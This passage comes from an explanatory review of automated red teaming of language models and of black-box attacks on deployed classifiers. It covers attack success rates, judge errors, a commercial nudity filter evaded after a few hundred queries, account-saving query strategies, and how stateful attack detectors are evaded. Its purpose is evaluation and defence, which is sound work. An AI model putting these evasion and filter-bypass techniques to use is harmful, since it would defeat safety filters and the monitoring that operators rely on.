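Rainbow Teaming rewrites prompts to fill a grid of topics and styles. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it on this target, which puts it at a disadvantage. The new method's lead comes from a test run by its own designers, but there is independent evidence for the weakness of plain reinforcement learning. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that plain reinforcement learning reached nearly 100% success with almost no diversity, and that curiosity brought only a partial, inconsistent improvement.

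The variety of attacks used in testing also affects how many weaknesses a developer can fix. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked. When they trained it on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks worked. Diversity remains hard to train for, however, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward helped some training runs but caused others to collapse.

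Neither GFlowNet paper tests Bayesian red teaming, although Lee, Kim and colleagues describe it, so it is unknown how it compares with these methods. Bayesian red teaming is appealing in practice because it needs no trained attacker and finds failures while it is still learning. Its main disadvantage is that it only tries prompts within a few words of those in its pool, whereas a trained attacker can write kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

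### Why a success rate needs its query budget

The rates in the last table are for prompts from trained attackers and exclude the queries used to train them. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training requires several replies from the target per prompt and can be costly. But the rates for Bayesian red teaming count every query to the target, including the random ones at the start. Comparing a 92% rate for a trained attacker with a 39% rate for Bayesian red teaming therefore does not show which would find more failures for the same money.

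Even for a single method, the success rate depends on when the tester stops. Another pool, from a dialogue dataset called ConvAI2, has about 116,000 lines. Random sampling against BlenderBot had a success rate of 1.1%, so roughly 1,280 of the lines cause failures. Selection found about 860 of these, or two thirds, by querying about a sixth of the pool (20,000 lines). Its success rate was 4.3%, and no method limited to unedited lines could have exceeded 6.4% in that many queries. If the tester had queried the whole pool, selection would have ended at 1.1%, the same as random sampling.

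The number of attempts per input also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack drew 392 replies per request and was judged on the most promising one, while the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Some of the requests were not really harmful, so the figure overstates the danger, but it shows how much repetition alone can raise the success rate.

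In the tests by Lee and colleagues, BlenderBot always gave its most likely reply, so one query per input was enough. Many deployed chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an input that passes once may fail later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that among prompts with no failures in five tries, some were predictably more likely than others to fail when tried more times. For such chatbots, a useful report gives both the number of inputs and the number of tries per input.

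### When the scoring classifier is wrong

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier makes mistakes and that a search for high scores may exploit them. To check, they asked three people to judge each of 500 random BlenderBot exchanges per method, and counted an exchange as offensive if at least two of them said it was.

| Method | Flagged by classifier | Offensive to human judges | Both |
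|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, few-shot prompting | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Earlier generator, fine-tuned | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Bayesian red teaming, editing | 224 | 186 | 131 |

Bayesian red teaming clearly found more failures, whether judged by the classifier or by people. The fine-tuned generator scored much better than the few-shot one under the classifier, but the human judges found them equal.

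People agreed with 58.5% of the classifier's flags for Bayesian red teaming, against 38.2% and 28.1% for the two generators. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the search did not exploit the classifier's errors much. But the percentage would also rise if real failures were more common. A better check is how often the classifier flagged exchanges that the human judges considered harmless. It flagged 93 of 314 such exchanges (30%) for Bayesian red teaming, compared with 8% for the few-shot generator and 14% for the fine-tuned one. The edited exchanges may have been closer to the borderline, but one would also expect these figures if the search had learned to exploit the classifier to some extent.

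Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the classifier catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, two models both fail half the time and the classifier is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of errors on the two, one model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

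Newer judges, which are often language models, have similar problems. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the output's style could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human assessments when the attacks and models varied. Nasr and colleagues dealt with this by checking their successful attacks by hand, which is practical for the failures a search returns but not for millions of ordinary conversations.

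### From test results to failures in ordinary use

The red-team search selected inputs that were predicted to make BlenderBot offend, so its 39.1% success rate is not an estimate of how often BlenderBot offends in ordinary conversation. Even the 0.8% rate from random sampling describes a pool of machine-written questions, and real users may ask about other things. To estimate a failure rate in use, a developer needs a sample that resembles real traffic, or a known correction for how the sample differs from it.

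*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a low-compute surrogate model to pick the most informative test items, then corrects for the uneven selection with a weighted average. This usually estimated average performance more accurately than random testing with the same number of items. Bayesian red teaming doesn't use these weights because its purpose is to find failures, not to measure how common they are.

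Averages reveal little about very rare failures, which may never appear in a test of a thousand queries but do appear among billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often such failures will occur from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, which is a straight line on log-log axes, so they fit that line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger n.

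Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures.

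When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also point out that risk can build up even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

These forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. They note that optimized search, by contrast, can find failures too rare to come up in practice. After Bayesian red teaming finds a failure, a developer would still have to estimate how often users send similar inputs. If some users are attackers, that frequency can change as soon as one of them finds the same failure.

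## Do these attacks threaten deployed systems, and what protects them?

The success of these methods against a deployed service depends on what the service returns and how its operator reacts to suspicious queries. Neither limited the attacks in the group's classifier experiments, because the models returned exact scores and no operator was monitoring queries.

### What real APIs return

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker needs. They think a deployed API will most likely return scores for only its top few labels. Google's Cloud Vision API draws on tens of thousands of labels, so a full list of scores would hardly help ordinary customers. Clarifai's models return at most 200 labels. Only one of the surveyed attacks, a 2018 variant of NES, was designed specifically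 for such partial scores.

Returning only the top few labels and their scores does little to stop an attacker who would accept any wrong label. Until the attack succeeds, the correct label stays at the top of the list with its score visible, and the standard loss function depends on that score alone. For a sentiment classifier with two classes, shortening the list hides nothing, because one probability gives the other. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has a harder task, since that label may not appear in the list. For this case, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score, and allowed 100,000 queries per image. The adapted attack clearly beat the NES variant, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better still. Existing methods therefore seem to gain little from a partial score, although better ones may follow.

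Rounding scores can hinder even an attacker who would accept any wrong label. If a change to one block of the image lowers the correct label's score from 0.9012 to 0.8987, a service that reports two decimals returns 0.90 both times, so the query gives the group's image attack no information.

The red-teaming method needs no scores from the operator, and it is the only one of the group's methods tested on a company's hosted models. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 chatbots, which are far behind current models, so the results show that the method works through a commercial API but don't show how often today's chatbots fail.

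### A test on a commercial image filter

Attacks on commercial image classifiers are expensive to test, and the few early tests used only three to five images each. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) used 200 images against a commercial filter for nudity and sexual content. The filter rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. They started with RayS, an attack that only needs to know whether an image was flagged.

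RayS took 225 queries to get an image past the filter, with a typical perturbation of 32/255. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it took 328 queries, but the typical perturbation was only 8/255. The changes that got past the filter were noticeable, though the images kept their content. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that the filter was harder to fool because a real service accepts only ordinary image files, which limit each colour value to 256 levels. Attacks on research models often rely on differences much smaller than one level.

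The test shows that hiding both the weights and the exact scores does not prevent an attack. For some deployed models, the operator can't limit the number of queries either. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that conceals the weights.

### Why flagged queries cost more

A content filter exists to catch forbidden material, so an attacker who keeps sending it may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

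cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the filter catches, c₀ is the ordinary price of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of getting caught. According to Meta's rules in 2023, a user lost the right to post for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but could upload 1,000 photos to a single album. From such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

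Older attacks ignore this difference. On a ResNet-50, at least half the queries of every decision-based attack measured were assigned to the class the attacker wanted to escape, and for Boundary Attack the share was 84%. Many of these attacks repeatedly search the line between an unflagged image and the flagged one for the point where the classification changes. With 1,000 possible positions, a binary search takes about ten queries, about half of which trigger a flag. Moving in small steps from the unflagged end can take 1,000 queries but triggers only one flag. Taking large steps first and then small ones triggers two flags and needs at most about 63 queries.

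With searches of this kind, RayS needed 311 queries instead of 225 on the commercial filter, but only 79 triggered a flag, down from 172. If each account survives seven flags, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

Score-based attacks do worse by this measure because they start from the forbidden image, so almost every query before the first success triggers a flag. The group's image attack needed a median of 237 queries on Inception v3, which would use up about 34 accounts against a filter with the same seven-flag rule. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security filter would return scores.

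This protection exists only where some labels are forbidden. A photo-tagging service, for example, has no reason to suspend a user because it correctly recognized a cat in their photo. The protection also does nothing against an attacker who prepares the image entirely on a substitute model and sends only the finished version, although such attacks succeed less often.

### Detecting an attack from its pattern of queries

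Stateful detection looks for suspicious patterns across successive queries, so it can protect a photo-tagging service as well as a content filter. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that an attacker changes the image in small steps and has to test many points around the current version, so successive queries lie close together. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that uses this similarity by reducing each image to a set of short codes and raising an alarm when too many of them match those of an earlier query.

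Attackers can adapt to this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that such codes only approximate similarity, and it presents a low-resource attack on Blacklight's measure. In an earlier attack, OARS, attackers use the detector's reactions to learn how different their queries must be to avoid an alarm.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between queries instead of the images themselves. The change at query x_i is δ_i = x_i − x_{i−1}, and they measure the cosine of the angle between δ_{i−1} and δ_i. Suppose an attacker adds three random patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ in turn to the same image. With thousands of colour values, random patterns are almost exactly perpendicular and have almost the same length L. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Their dot product is −L² and each has length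 √2·L, so the cosine is −L²/2L² = −0.5. HopSkipJump, a common decision-based attack, produces many values near −0.5. NES adds each pattern and then subtracts it, which by a similar calculation gives −0.71. Ordinary users' photos produce a wide spread of values.

The detector, GWAD, collects the last 256 values and passes their distribution to a small neural network. Park and colleagues did not test the image attack from Song's group, but GWAD would probably detect it. The attack's first round changes separate blocks of equal size one at a time. These changes are also perpendicular, so the cosines should again be near −0.5.

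The table also includes PIHA, another detector that compares images. The first two rows show the share of attack queries detected, the next two show how often the adapted attacks succeeded, and the last two show the false alarm rate.

| Test | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, detected | 24.0% | 38.1% | 99.98% |
| NES, detected | 99.96% | 94.7% | 100% |
| NES adapted with OARS, success | 98% | 82% | 0% |
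| Square Attack adapted with OARS, success | 96% | 100% | 5% |
| ImageNet photos, false alarms | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Very similar film frames, false alarms | 25.5% | 26.2% | 18.0% |

Even GWAD's false-alarm rate of 0.03% would mean 300 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million photos daily. GWAD is barely usable on consecutive film frames, because harmless queries there resemble each other almost as much as an attacker's do. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* treats the conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms as a basic property of such defences.

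An attacker can also hide the pattern by mixing in harmless images. GWAD still caught every attack with 1.5 harmless images per attack query, but only about 80% with two and almost none with ten. Park and colleagues then added a filter that discards images unlike the recent ones before they reach GWAD, which restored detection to above 99%. Mixing also increases the number of queries an attacker needs. With 2.5 harmless images per attack query, one attack's average rose from 2,221 to 7,095.

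Short attacks may be harder to catch than these figures suggest. Park and colleagues measured detection on sequences of 100,000 attack queries, but Square Attack needed a median of only 24 queries on Inception v3, less than a tenth of GWAD's window. An attacker altering a single image might finish before a clear pattern emerges. Spreading the queries across several accounts would also make detection harder if the operator checks each account separately.

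*Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports that a similar detector for text caught over 99.9% of attacks by several existing methods. Such tests are weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who knows about it, as Blacklight's results against OARS show.

### What real attackers do

Many attackers may never need such methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which was unsure about some 9,000 of them in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

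This evidence is incomplete because victims may not notice a successful attack, and a sample of pages the detector classified with low confidence would not include any it confidently misclassified. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

Their title also doesn't rule out attacks like those of Song's group, which work without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who also searches by query, trying random changes to a file and keeping the best one. People can search this way without an algorithm. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

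A deployed system is often harder to attack through repeated queries than a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines several layers and comes with a delay, so an attacker doesn't get the quick, clear feedback that the research attacks depend on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders are not supposed to be able to query.

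*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveys 271 industry practitioners and concludes that all six of the most studied kinds of attack are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that is rarely available. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most applications may have no immediate need for models that resist such attacks, because other design choices can reduce the risk without making the model less accurate. This is plausible for a system like Facebook's spam detection, but less convincing for a service that immediately shows anyone its classification, since the commercial image filter was fooled after a few hundred queries.

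### Language models

A chatbot provider can also penalize failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer, and the provider suspends an account after seven refusals. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, and so about 14 accounts.

There is less reason to rely on the models' own resistance. In a position paper, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that later evaluations exposed flaws in most defences that had once seemed effective, and warn that research on language models risks repeating this history. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, which suggests that the warning is justified.

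*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than they were for small changes to images. A tester can check exactly whether a change to an image is within ε and whether the label is wrong, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Even a provider that reports attack success by number of attempts therefore has to choose what counts as a success.

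### The group's defence for images in transit

The defence from Song's group addresses a narrower problem. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) considers an honest user who uploads a photo to a service that labels it automatically. An interceptor alters the photo on the way so that the service gives it a wrong and perhaps insulting label. Because the user has the photo first, they can change it slightly before sending it so that the interceptor's changes have less effect.

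Let x_o be the original photo, c(x_o) the label that the classifier gives it and x_r the version that the user sends. The defence looks for

min over x_r of [ max over x_a of ℓ(x_a, c(x_o)) ],

with ‖x_r − x_o‖ ≤ δ and ‖x_a − x_r‖ ≤ ε.

Here x_a is the interceptor's version, ℓ is the classifier's loss for the original label, δ limits the user's changes, and ε limits the interceptor's. The two limits are equal in the experiments. The inner problem simulates the interceptor by running PGD from several random points around x_r to find the changes that most increase the loss. The outer problem then moves x_r a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss and trims the result to stay within δ of the original. The two steps then repeat.

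If the worst loss is below log 2 (about 0.693), the classifier gives the original label more than half the probability under every change the interceptor is permitted to make, so none of those changes can alter the label. PGD only approximates the worst case, so a low measured loss does not prove that the label is safe. Moon and colleagues also developed a way to train classifiers for which such stable points are easier to find.

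The table shows the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack. Both kinds of interceptor know the classifier fully, but only the one in the last column knows about the defence. The ℓ∞ tests limit the change to each colour value, and the ℓ2 tests limit the overall size of the change.

| Test | No defence | Defence, ordinary adversarial training | Defence, group's training | Group's training, interceptor knows of the defence |
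|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 51.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 27.5% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 71.2% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, ε = 3.0 | 27.6% | 43.3% | 43.6% | 47.5% |

In the ℓ∞ tests, nearly all of the improvement comes from moving the image, and the new training adds only about one percentage point.

The better-informed interceptor does worse in three of the four tests because it faces a stricter rule for success. Its version must stay within ε of the original photo, which only the user has seen. The interceptor tries to recover the original by running the defence backwards, but the defence can start from a random point near the photo, which makes the recovery inaccurate. In the ℓ∞ tests, the attack didn't reduce accuracy at all. A real interceptor might not care about the distance to a photo that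 nobody else has, so the lower of the last two figures in each row is the safer estimate. By that estimate, the defence still raises accuracy by about 10 to 31 percentage points.

The defence also works with randomized smoothing, in which the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. This can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the label. The share of images with a correct and certified label rose from 55.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.7% to 27.9% on ImageNet.

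The defence requires computing the classifier's gradients, which a customer of an ordinary API can't do. The company would have to process the photo itself or give the user's device a copy of the model. Most services already use encrypted connections, which stop an ordinary interceptor from altering a photo, so the defence matters mainly when encryption fails or the photo passes through an untrusted intermediary.

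The defence also preserves the classifier's mistakes. Users don't normally label their photos, so the defence stabilizes whatever label the classifier gives the original. In the ImageNet tests, the group's classifiers were wrong on about 39% of images even without an attack, and the defence would make those wrong labels harder to change. Finally, the defence relies on an honest sender, but in the group's own attacks on classifiers, the sender is the attacker, who has no reason to make the image more stable.
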